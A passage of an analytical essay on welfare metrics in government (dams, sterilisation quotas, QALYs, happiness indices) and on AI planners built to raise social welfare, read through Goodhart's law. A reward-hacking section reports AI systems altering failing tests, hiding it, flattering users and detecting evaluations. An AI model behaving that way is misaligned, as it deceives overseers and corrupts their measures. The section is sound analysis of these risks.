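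People may also use the scale differently. Suppose two residents of one town both answer 5, and two residents of another answer 3 and 8. The second town has the higher average, 5.5. But if each step below 5 represents twice as much wellbeing as each step above it, the person at 3 is four units worse off than someone at 5, while the person at 8 is only three units better off, so the first town is doing better. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that this problem can overturn many comparisons between groups. The Treasury relies on research suggesting that people treat the steps as equal, which is plausible but hard to prove.

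The lack of a known scandal in Britain or New Zealand is weak evidence against Frey and Stutzer's argument, because little has depended on the number in either country. No British official's promotion is known to depend on WELLBYs, so officials had little reason to distort the figure, whereas Bihar's teachers could lose their salaries over sterilisations. The figure has also had little visible effect on what the British government does.

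Layard's plan would change this by making departments compete for money on their wellbeing ratios. They could not easily alter a national survey, but they could choose which study to cite for their own programme's effect. In the example above, citing an estimate of 0.3 points instead of 0.2 would add £2.6 million to the estimated benefits, and the programme would pass even at the lowest price.

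## What the eight cases share and where they differ

The eight numbers differed widely in how much power they had and how badly they went wrong. The table sets them side by side.

| Case and number | What depended on it | Who could alter it | Main distortion | People it missed | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American dams: benefit-cost ratio | The Corps' recommendation to Congress | Corps economists and their superiors | Inflated benefits | Displaced communities | Outside audits, a whistle-blower, late compensation |
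| India: income per head, pursued through sterilisation quotas | Officials' pay, jobs and promotion | State governments and local officials | Forced operations, many of which prevented few births | The people sterilised | The 1977 election |
| American regulation: net benefit, including the value of a statistical life | White House approval of major rules | Agencies and the White House | Omitted benefits, shifting discount rates | Foreigners, under some presidents | Laws that set standards regardless of cost |
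| Oregon: cost per QALY | Medicaid coverage, though the first list never took effect | Practitioners and commissioners | Bad data, high ranks for minor treatments | Nobody entirely, but disabled people's survival counted for less | Commissioners' judgement, a federal veto |
| China: GDP growth and accident deaths | Promotion | Local officials and statistics bureaus | False figures, building on credit | Migrants, people who breathed the smoke | Central data collection, wider criteria |
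| England: cost per QALY | NHS funding for new medicines | Companies, through their forecasts; ministers, who now set the limit | One-sided exceptions | Patients who lose other care | Committees, price discounts, appeals |
| Bhutan: happiness index | Some planning goals and funds | Government researchers | Very low weight on rights | Expelled Lhotshampa | Nothing so far |
| Britain, New Zealand and Dubai: life satisfaction or service ratings | Little | Analysts, and clerks in Dubai | None documented | Children, most people in prisons and care homes (Britain) | Britain's ban on ranking unrelated projects by ratio |

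### Four kinds of failure

Some numbers measured the wrong thing even when everyone reported them honestly. GDP counts a road that nobody uses, and income per head can rise just because there are fewer poor people. Even with accurate data, Oregon's formula would have let small benefits to many patients outweigh saving one life.

Other numbers were false. Corps officials changed the Mississippi data, and Liaoning inflated its output for years.

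Officials also did real work that raised the number without helping people much. Chinese cities borrowed to build roads, and Indian officials sterilised elderly widowers. Audits can catch false reports, but they don't catch this problem, because the roads exist and the operations took place.

Finally, the metrics left out some people's welfare. The Corps never counted the ties between neighbours at Fort Berthold, and Bhutan's researchers don't survey the refugee camps.

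Several cases belong under more than one heading, and China belongs under all four. EPA's decision to stop pricing the health gains from cleaner air is hard to place because the people who breathe the air have standing and EPA didn't invent any figures. The decision is closest to measuring the wrong thing, although EPA had measured the right thing before.

### Where Goodhart's law fits

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants. In each, using a proxy to pursue a goal weakens the relationship between the two.

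The "regressional" variant requires no bad behaviour. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scores also means selecting for overestimates. Suppose 100 dams would each return $1 for every dollar spent, and honest engineers overestimate half by 30 cents and underestimate the other half by 30 cents. A test that approves benefit-cost ratios above 1 will pass the 50 overestimated dams, each with a reported ratio of 1.3.

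Auditors who examine only Corps projects that passed will find mostly errors that made the projects look better, even if engineers make just as many that make projects look worse. The lopsided errors on the Delaware are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they appear, though chance can't explain why officials changed the data on the Mississippi.

An "extremal" failure occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions stops holding outside them. Somewhat fewer births may raise income per head, but a country with no births eventually has no workers. China's growth figures are also a fairly good example, since they tracked household spending while the targets were easy to beat but largely stopped doing so when the targets became hard for cities to reach.

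In the "causal" variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses wind records to plan windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. In India, the number of sterilisations was a rough guide to births prevented while many couples came forward because they wanted no more children. It became a much worse guide once officials sterilised whoever they could find.

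The "adversarial" variant involves other people with their own aims. Sometimes they already had those aims, like Corps officials who favoured large construction projects. Sometimes the reward creates the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A better-documented example is the Chinese county that recruited a shareholder with a 0.02% stake to meet its investment target.

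Falsification fits the adversarial variant well, and misdirected work mostly does too, although the Indian case is also causal. Numbers that measured the wrong thing from the start fit poorly, because they could fail without any relationship breaking down. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the regulator has a definite goal, but Oregon's critics and defenders disagreed about the goal itself, because they disagreed about whether many small benefits can outweigh a life.

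Lack of standing doesn't fit any of the variants of Goodhart's law. They define failure by the regulator's intended goal, so a government that never meant to count the refugees loses nothing, by its own standard, when its index omits them. Someone who looked only for Goodhart's law would miss some of the worst injustices in these cases.

### Strong rewards for one task

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why a reward can do harm even when the measurement is perfectly accurate. They model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker divides limited effort between the tasks, and each extra hour on one makes an hour on the others harder.

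A hypothetical mayor will willingly work eight hours a day for a fixed salary. The city needs both factories and schools, and its benefit is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. If the mayor has no reason to prefer either task and follows instructions to split the day evenly, the benefit is 4 × 4 = 16. Suppose the government then rewards growth but not schooling, because it can measure only growth. The mayor now works ten hours a day, all on factories, and the benefit is 10 × 0 = 0.

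In a model like this, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. More generally, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. The case for weak rewards is less strong if work on one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the first then encourages both.

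The argument for fixed pay also assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a reward. Defenders of China's growth score doubt that local officials would have done so, and think they might have lived off bribes instead. If the defenders are right, officials on a fixed salary might have built neither factories nor schools, and a distorted incentive might be better than none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, or restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one more. A government worried about debt could cap a mayor's borrowing, which may be harder to game than another target in the mayor's assessment.

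### Whether higher stakes did more harm

The table broadly supports the idea that people game a number more when they personally have more to lose. Gaming was most widespread in India and China, where pay and promotion depended on the figures. There is little evidence of gaming in Bhutan or in the life-satisfaction surveys.

The amount of money at stake is a poorer guide. NICE's recommendations commit the NHS to billions of pounds, but its committee members don't win promotion by approving drugs. Even without any falsification, NICE's limit may have deprived the population of more than a million years of healthy life, if other NHS care produces a QALY for £15,000.

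The eight cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of stakes. Comparisons within a country are more informative, and the best is Zeng and Zhou's study of Chinese mayors. It found that exaggeration depended on whether a mayor could still be promoted, and that it disappeared once growth counted for less. In India, sterilisations tripled in the year that states tied them to pay and careers, but this is weaker evidence because the government had also suspended ordinary political life.

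Several decisions can also depend on the same number. White House budget staff told GAO that they consider whether a Corps project's benefit-cost ratio is at least 2.5 when choosing projects for the president's budget request. A dam with a ratio of 1.4 passes the Corps' test but may be left out of the request, so its planners still have a reason to look for more benefits.

### What would have happened anyway

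India is the hardest case to judge. The country had contraception targets for thirty years, but the mass round-ups happened during the Emergency. Every state heard the same argument about income per head, yet coercion was generally worst where Sanjay Gandhi had the most influence. This suggests that unchecked political power explains most of the coercion.

But the numbers mattered too. The country's leaders justified sterilisation by its effect on income per head, a measure that counted a forced operation only as a gain. Chief ministers used the quotas to compete for Sanjay Gandhi's favour, and each teacher had a set number of people to find. Without these numbers, the Emergency would still have brought abuses, but probably far fewer forced sterilisations.

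Bhutan's expulsions came before the index, so critics can fairly blame the index at most for helping foreign admirers overlook them. The index also gives the government no reason to let the refugees return, because their lives abroad don't affect the score.

The flooding of Fort Berthold might also have happened without a cost-benefit test, since Congress was trading votes for water projects long before 1936. The tribes had little power to refuse, and in 1992 Congress acknowledged that the government had not justly compensated them or the Standing Rock tribe, as GAO later noted. The fault in the test itself was that it understated the loss.

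In Oregon, prejudice affected the list when people overruled the formula, as when the commissioners moved liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis out of the covered part.

### Deciding without a number

When officials decide without an explicit calculation, they can favour their friends, and the people who lose may never find out. Pakistan's cash payments to poor families show how large this problem can be. Elected politicians chose the recipients until a reform that began around 2010. The government then surveyed households' possessions, calculated a poverty score for each household, and paid those that scored as poor. The score replaced personal judgement with a formula, although it isn't a welfare metric for the whole population.

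In *Data, discretion and institutional capacity*, Haseeb and Vyborny (2020) compared the home villages of elected politicians with those of the rivals they had beaten. Before the reform, households in the winners' villages were three times as likely to receive the payment, and members of the winner's clan there were more than six times as likely. After the reform, the clan's advantage disappeared. More of the money reached poor families across the province studied, an improvement that Haseeb and Vyborny value at seven times the reform's administrative cost.

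Better information can't fully explain the change, because the politicians could already see which of their neighbours were well off and had paid some of them anyway. Some favouritism may have survived, since politicians still seemed to help people from their own villages with identity cards and appeals. Haseeb and Vyborny cite an earlier study in which households preferred the results of local discretion to those of a formula, so the Pakistani result may not apply where local leaders are fairer.

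Sweden allows a comparison closer to the American dams. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, examined 479 proposed roads and railways. The government had already picked 90 of them. Planners at the transport agencies and in the regions then chose others, with cost-benefit results available to them.

| Projects | Average net benefit per krona invested |
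|---|---|
| All proposals | 0.41 |
| Picked by the government | 0.45 |
| Planners' first choices | 0.91 |
| Rejected | 0.01 |

By this measure, the government's choices were hardly better than random. If larger projects count for more, they only just broke even, while the planners' first choices returned 0.7. But the study uses the planners' own metric, so it can't show that the planners' choices did more good. Many of the government's projects were also left over from an earlier plan, and Eliasson and Lundberg had chaired the committee that developed the calculations.

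Other evidence suggests that politics influenced decisions when the calculation did not. *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) found that governments in Sweden and Norway tended to favour regions that strongly supported them. In Norway, neither costs nor benefits seemed to affect which roads the government chose. A calculation can still improve projects when politicians ignore its result. Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) found that Swedish planners who had to submit a project to cost-benefit analysis seemed to trim its cost without losing much of its benefit, even though the final choice was political.

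England tried relaxing its own rule through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which removed the need for a drug to be cost-effective (Chamberlain, Owen-Smith and colleagues, 2014, *Professional experiences of accessing cancer drugs in the NHS*). Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues (2017), in *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?*, reviewed 47 uses of drugs that the fund covered in January 2015. NICE had already rejected 26 of those uses as poor value. Only 18 had been shown to extend life, typically by about three months. Some of the others may have helped patients in ways that trials hadn't yet shown, but the fund paid for them without waiting for that evidence.

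Research on prediction also favours formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical rules were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' judgement, but in many of the studies the two did about equally well. Researchers could also check these predictions later. A formula may therefore be the better way to forecast how many barges will use a lock, but no later observation can settle how much a displaced family's loss should count against cheaper grain.

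Oregon is a counterexample, since it shows that a formula with bad inputs can do worse than people who notice that its results look absurd. The lists that the commissioners rearranged by hand came closer to published estimates of cost-effectiveness than the formula's list did.

### What limited the harm

Bhutan's index and the life-satisfaction surveys did little harm, mainly because little depended on them. England and Oregon are more instructive, since their numbers were meant to determine what care patients got. NICE's narrow scope means one bad estimate affects one medicine, whereas an error in a national growth target affects every city. Both systems also gave people the discretion to reject a strange result before it hurt anyone. The alcoholic cirrhosis decision shows the drawback of that discretion. NICE publishes its reasons, which makes such a decision easier to challenge.

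Appeals help only people who know that a decision has harmed them, so they can't help most NHS patients who lose other care. In Pakistan, the appeals process may also have given well-connected villagers another way to get into the programme.

Outside data can stop a bad project. In assessing proposed jetties at Oregon Inlet, in North Carolina, the Corps assumed that each of the 56 fishing boats that regularly used the inlet suffered about $7,000 of damage a year. Coast Guard records showed damage to only about ten, averaging about $1,700 a year. GAO also found that up-to-date figures on larger trawlers would have cut one estimate of the project's benefits by about 90%. The federal agencies involved agreed not to build the jetties. Satellite images of city lights also helped researchers expose false growth figures in China.

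Legal limits protect people even when the calculation goes against them. Disability law forced Oregon to revise its list, and the Clean Air Act has kept the particle standard in place while EPA tries to abandon it. The law can also force an agency to investigate itself. After Sweeney reported the Corps, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2000) required the Defense Department to investigate. The department had 60 days to report, but it obtained four extensions and took most of a year. Its investigation confirmed much of what he had said. The doctors who objected to the sterilisations at Uttawar had no such office to turn to, and the clinic's staff went ahead.

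## AI systems built to raise a measure of social welfare

One response to self-interested officials is to give the calculation to a machine, which has no career to protect. Researchers have built several AI systems explicitly to raise a measure of welfare. Most have governed only simulated economies, or small groups of people playing games for a few pounds. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the people who built these systems, places the field largely at the proof-of-concept stage. Facebook's news feed and a formula for cash aid in Jordan have affected real lives, but neither was designed to raise welfare as directly.

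### Taxes designed in simulation

Researchers at the software company Salesforce and a colleague at Harvard built the AI Economist, which sets taxes in a small simulated world. Four or ten simulated people gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Some earn more per house than others. Each learns by trial and error to get as many coins as possible for as little work as possible. A separate program, the planner, sets the tax rates for each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally among the simulated people. It also learns by trial and error, but its goal is to raise a measure of social welfare.

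Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tried two such measures in *The AI Economist*. One multiplies total income by a score for equality between 0 and 1. An economy with an income of 100 and an equality score of 0.6 gets 60, while one with an income of 80 and an equality score of 0.8 gets 64, so the planner should choose the poorer but more equal economy. The other averages everyone's wellbeing, giving more weight to people with low incomes.

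They compared the planner's taxes with those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people react to tax. With four people, the planner's taxes scored over 12% higher than the formula's on the first measure and over 8% higher on the second. With ten people, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version, had reported a 16% gain on the first measure.

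The planner did better partly because Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder made that builder buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the people who gathered them. The planner could learn such effects from experience. High earners also learned, without being instructed, to game the tax system by moving income from one year to another so that more of it fell into low tax brackets, but the planner's taxes still gave the best results.

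The simulated people could only game taxes in ways the simulation allowed. They couldn't emigrate, hide their income or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the welfare ranking could change if people had such options, or if the researchers chose a different welfare measure. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the original study's tax rates were above 50% at every income and reached 80% for lower earners, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues warned that their own results were not ready to be used as policy.

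Later versions use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used them to simulate up to 100 workers, with incomes and occupations based on American census data. The workers' instructions also included opinions about tax. One was an entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punished success. Another language model proposed tax rates and was given the resulting change in welfare.

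The paper's abstract reports an improvement on Saez's solutions, but its detailed results show the opposite. With the seven American tax brackets, the AI planner's rates raised welfare by 93% over current federal rates, while a schedule the researchers found by adjusting the planner's rates raised it by 114%. With three brackets, Saez's method also beat the planner. However, both of the better schedules started from the planner's solution, and the model was small and far weaker than those of late 2026. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a similar planner beat Saez's formula in its own simulation.

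The welfare measure in Karten and colleagues' paper has a flaw that a more thorough planner might exploit. It divides each worker's wellbeing by their pre-tax income, which is meant to favour the poor. For example, a worker with a wellbeing of 10 and an income of 100 adds 0.10 to the total. If a new tax makes the worker work less, so that their wellbeing falls to 9 and their income to 60, their contribution rises to 0.15 even though they are worse off.

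### A redistribution rule trained on votes

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, tried to avoid choosing a welfare measure by training an AI planner to win votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an investment game over ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same amount or less. Players could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before the planner divided it among them.

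Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows three standard ways to divide it.

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

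The third rule rewards poorer players for giving a large share of what they have. But the richest player finishes with 7.5 coins and would have finished with 10 by contributing nothing. If that player stops contributing, there is much less to share.

The researchers first trained programs to imitate how people played and voted, then trained the planner to win those programs' votes. The resulting rule resembled the third rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. New groups of people then compared it with each standard rule. It won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. It also won 63% against people whom the researchers had trained and paid to divide the money. But where starting wealth was most unequal, it had no clear advantage over the third rule.

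A rival planner trained with purely self-interested simulated players did worse. It paid mainly the three poorer players, so the richest soon stopped contributing and the whole group ended up with less. This suggests that a planner needs good data on how real people behave. Koster and colleagues also warn that majority voting can favour the many at the expense of the few. In one run of the LLM Economist, two simulated workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up with about 25% less wellbeing.

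For its next planner, the DeepMind team returned to a welfare measure, the total money players took home. In the new game, the planner handed out resources from a shared pool, and players chose how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed its starting size of 200. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* that players under this planner kept about two and a half times as much as under the best standard rule, with less inequality. The planner cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds.

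The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the planner. It gave resources mostly to players who had returned the most, and shared them more equally only when the pool was almost full. When the pool held 180 units, the rule split about 10% of the money equally, and at 190 units about 32%. A retrained planner earned players slightly more than this rule, but with more inequality, and players clearly preferred the simple rule because they found it fairer and easier to understand.

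The planner therefore did better on its welfare measure, but the people it served thought it was worse. Their opinion may be partly due to the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the AI planner's goal. Even so, people may reasonably care about understanding a rule that governs them, and total earnings don't measure how well they understand it.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this work to simulated players in networks and also finds problems with both purely equal and purely proportional sharing. It recommends judging such systems by whether people can inspect their principles as well as their total results.

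### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook ran a much larger experiment. In late 2017 the company publicly accepted research suggesting that talking with friends online can be good for people and that passive scrolling may make them feel worse. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, then told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, and in 2018 the company changed how it ranked posts in the news feed.

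Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how Facebook ranked posts. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful. It used the answers to train a model that predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions, and ranked those posts higher. The feed was therefore optimized for predicted survey answers, with the answers serving as a proxy for meaningful interaction and meaningful interaction as a proxy for wellbeing. If the predictions or either proxy were poor, the feed could succeed by its own measure without making anyone happier.

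Facebook was willing to have people use its site less. It estimated that related changes to its video product had cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, or about 5%. But according to Partnership on AI, which Facebook helps fund, the company published no evaluation of whether the changes improved anyone's wellbeing.

Internal documents reported in The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) later showed that a "like" earned a post one point while a substantial comment earned 30. Angry arguments produce many comments, and Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%. The parties had no access to the formula, but they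 could see which posts did well.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. Twitter's ranking showed users more angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger in the feed, but it may also have shown them fewer views they disagreed with.

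### Jordan's ranking of poor households

Jordan uses a formula to decide who receives cash aid under its Takaful programme. The formula is much simpler than these AI planners and measures poverty instead of the whole population's welfare, but families' incomes depend on it. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the formula ranks applicants from poorest to least poor using 57 indicators, such as household size, car ownership, and electricity and water use. The government had not published how much each indicator counted.

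Many of these indicators are weak proxies for poverty. Some applicants told Human Rights Watch they thought the formula had ranked them as too well-off because they owned a car, even though the car was old and they needed it to get to work. The formula also treats larger households as poorer but counts only Jordanian citizens. A Jordanian woman who marries a foreigner can't pass her citizenship to her husband or children, so her household looks smaller and less needy than it is.

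The World Bank, which has lent money for the programme, generally defends ranking households by arguing that a limited budget does more good when it goes to the poorest. Suppose a country has a million households, 100,000 of them poor, and can afford full payments for 100,000. If a formula selects 100,000 households and 60,000 of them are poor, the poor receive 60% of the money. If the government divides the money equally among all households, the poor receive only 10%. But under the formula, 40,000 poor households get nothing.

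The Bank's argument is therefore a good reason to rank households if the alternative is to spread the same money thinly. Pakistan's poverty score also reduced favouritism by politicians. But neither point justifies keeping the weights secret or leaving a family's foreign members out of the count.

### When pursuing a proxy does harm

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a mathematical result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that helps explain why leaving something out of an objective is dangerous. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, restates the proof and improves part of the argument.

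Suppose that people value several things, that the objective counts only some of them, and that having more of any of them uses up limited resources. A system that maximizes the objective will then reduce everything the objective omits to its lowest possible level, because cutting an omitted good frees resources to raise something the objective counts.

Neth gives an example with two goods, *x* and *y*. Here *x* can be income, which the government measures, and *y* free time, which it doesn't. The true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Each extra unit of either good costs twice as much as the one before, and the limit on resources is:

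2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The government starts with 3 units of each and tries to raise income.

| | Income | Free time | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources go to income | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Some free time given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| All free time given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, pursuing income makes people better off because it uses spare resources. After that, each gain in income takes away free time that is worth more than the gain. A government that tracked only income would see steady progress throughout.

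Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a condition under which true value can fall without limit. Neth points out that this happens only if the omitted good can fall far enough. If the government starts with 2 units of each good, the true value is 4, and even giving up all free time raises it slightly, to 4.25. The condition also excludes cases where things can get only so bad, although a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

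Neth proposes a simpler condition. Maximizing a proxy makes things worse than doing nothing if people currently have some of a good that the proxy omits, and losing all of it would leave them worse off than they are now, whatever they gained in return. That seems true of many things governments don't measure, such as consent in India, where officials could meet their quotas faster without it.

The proof is a limited guide to real policy because it shows what happens if a system pursues its objective to the very end, not how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that cutting a good the objective omits always frees resources. But if sick workers produce less, even a government that cares only about income has a reason to keep them healthy. Neth argues that cost-benefit analysis is often self-defeating in the long run, but the American dams and the English price limit are weak evidence for this,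 because neither Congress nor NICE came close to pursuing its number to the very end.

Neth considers several remedies. A government could change the proxy whenever it stops working, use several proxies at once, or stop pursuing the proxy when things get worse. The last seems the most practical, but it requires someone to notice that people are worse off while the official figure is still rising, and some of the harm may not appear for years.

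### Reward hacking

AI systems already exploit faults in their objectives to score well in ways their designers did not intend, such as by altering a test that their code fails instead of fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Neth cites research showing that language models do this and hide it, and that models trained to please users may flatter or deceive them. He also cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained language models against a simplified measure of quality and found that true quality rose and then fell, as in the table above.

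Even rare cheating could matter in government. If a benefits agency used a model for a million decisions a year and the model cheated in 1% of them, the agency would have 10,000 cases of cheating to find each year. Tests before release may not reveal the true rate. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that advanced models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. An AI system can learn such a trick during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to design theirs.

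### Two arguments for putting welfare first

*Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) argues that designers should state a welfare objective openly, because systems that make predictions about people already have one. Designers who maximize accuracy treat every correct prediction as equally valuable, which is a judgement about whose interests matter.

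Suppose a school is choosing between two models that predict which of 100 pupils need extra help. A correct prediction is worth 10 points for each of the ten pupils most at risk of failing and 1 point for each of the others. The first model is right about 90 pupils but wrong about all ten at risk, so its predictions are worth 90 points. The second is right about only 85, including all ten at risk, so its predictions are worth 175 points and the school should choose it despite its lower accuracy.

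Rosenfeld and Xu would build social welfare into training in stages. Designers would first decide who most needs accurate predictions, then account for limits such as the number of places on a course, and finally account for people's own choices, since a pupil may refuse help. They admit it is hard to find out how much each person would benefit. If a school asks, every family has a reason to give the highest possible answer.

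Rosenfeld and Xu also consider several objections. More data would not make the problem disappear, they argue, because better predictions can't create more places on a course. They accept that welfare economics has a real limitation, since it requires a central authority to choose the weights and relies on comparisons between people. They see other approaches, such as letting people vote on a system's goals, as complementary.

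A third objection is that designers should keep prediction and policy apart, leaving the model to forecast and officials to decide what to do. Rosenfeld and Xu reply that research on fairness has shown the need to build social aims into training. Their reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because they don't discuss how separation helps auditors. An auditor can check a forecast of who will fail an exam against the results, but can't check a weight of 10 that way. Mixing the two in training makes it harder to tell whether a bad decision came from a mistaken forecast or from a value judgement that the public might reject.

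In *Rethinking EU AI policy*, a June 2026 summary of an Oxford Internet Institute working paper, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues say the public subsidises AI companies through tax breaks, cheap access to land and water, and weaker regulation, and gets little in return. They want governments to require subsidised companies to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and to hold the companies to those predictions. They would focus on close relationships, a sense of competence, and control over one's own life, all of which psychologists link to happiness. Chatbots may threaten all three by replacing friends, weakening skills and flattering users to keep them online.

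This proposal rightly centres on what the public gets for its money, for which economic growth is also only a proxy. But it would let companies forecast the benefits of their own work, as the Army engineers did for their dams. The effects would also be very hard to measure. At the British Treasury's price, raising life satisfaction by 0.01 points for 10 million people for one year would be worth £1.3 billion. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a randomised trial would need about 1.25 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. A company could therefore claim a large benefit that almost nobody could disprove.

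Governments could reduce this problem by paying for trials themselves and focusing on larger effects, such as whether pupils who use a chatbot still learn to write. They would also have to protect the surveys from manipulation, which Frey and Stutzer expected from any government that made happiness an official goal. A chatbot company would have more opportunity than a government to manipulate the answers, because the people who fill in the survey talk to its product every day.

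### How far the comparison with governments holds

Chinese mayors exaggerated growth to win promotion. An AI planner has no such motive, but training has a similar effect because it strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score. The company that owns the system also has its own interests. Rosenfeld and Xu note that commercial systems often optimise for revenue or users' attention, which can conflict with users' welfare.

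AI systems also compare far more policies than officials do. Zheng and colleagues say their method compares billions of economic designs. Comparing so many makes random errors in the score more dangerous. Suppose many policies are equally good, but each one's score includes some random error. On average, the best-scoring policy out of ten will look better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error, and the best out of a million by almost 4.9. A planner that considers more options therefore needs a more accurate measure, or it will mostly find policies whose benefits the measure overstates.

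Officials sometimes refuse to do what a target rewards. Doctors at Uttawar objected to sterilising ineligible men, and Oregon's commissioners rejected a list that followed their own formula. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that people often ignore even obvious ways to improve a score, but that an AI model won't ignore them. Speed also makes AI systems more dangerous. A new ranking rule can reach every user of a social network within days, whereas the Corps of Engineers took decades to plan a channel, which gave auditors time to find mistakes in the plan.

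A government can test an AI planner before using it. Koster and colleagues used simulated players to predict fairly accurately how new groups of people would respond to rules they had never seen. Indira Gandhi's government had no comparable way to test sterilisation quotas. But a four-player game is far simpler than a country, and a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* cites a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still underdeveloped.

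A single planner may also coordinate people better than many separate ones. In the DeepMind team's second game, players who looked after only themselves could empty the shared pool, and AI agents that each served a single user might do the same. But an agent that serves everyone has to weigh people's interests against each other, and if it does this badly, nobody has an agent of their own to object on their behalf.

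AI systems can also handle many measures at once, which busy officials find difficult. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends keeping such measures separate, because a combined score hides the trade-offs between them. One way to do this is to set a minimum for each. In Neth's example, a planner that must keep free time at 2 or above stops at an income of 4 and a true value of 6, no worse than where it started. The minimum works even if nobody knows exactly what free time is worth, but someone still has to measure free time.

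More computing power can't supply information about people who are missing from the data. Koster and colleagues recruited players only from Britain and the United States, and Karten and colleagues based their simulated workers on American records. An AI planner for Bhutan that learned from the national happiness survey would have no information about the refugees in Nepal.
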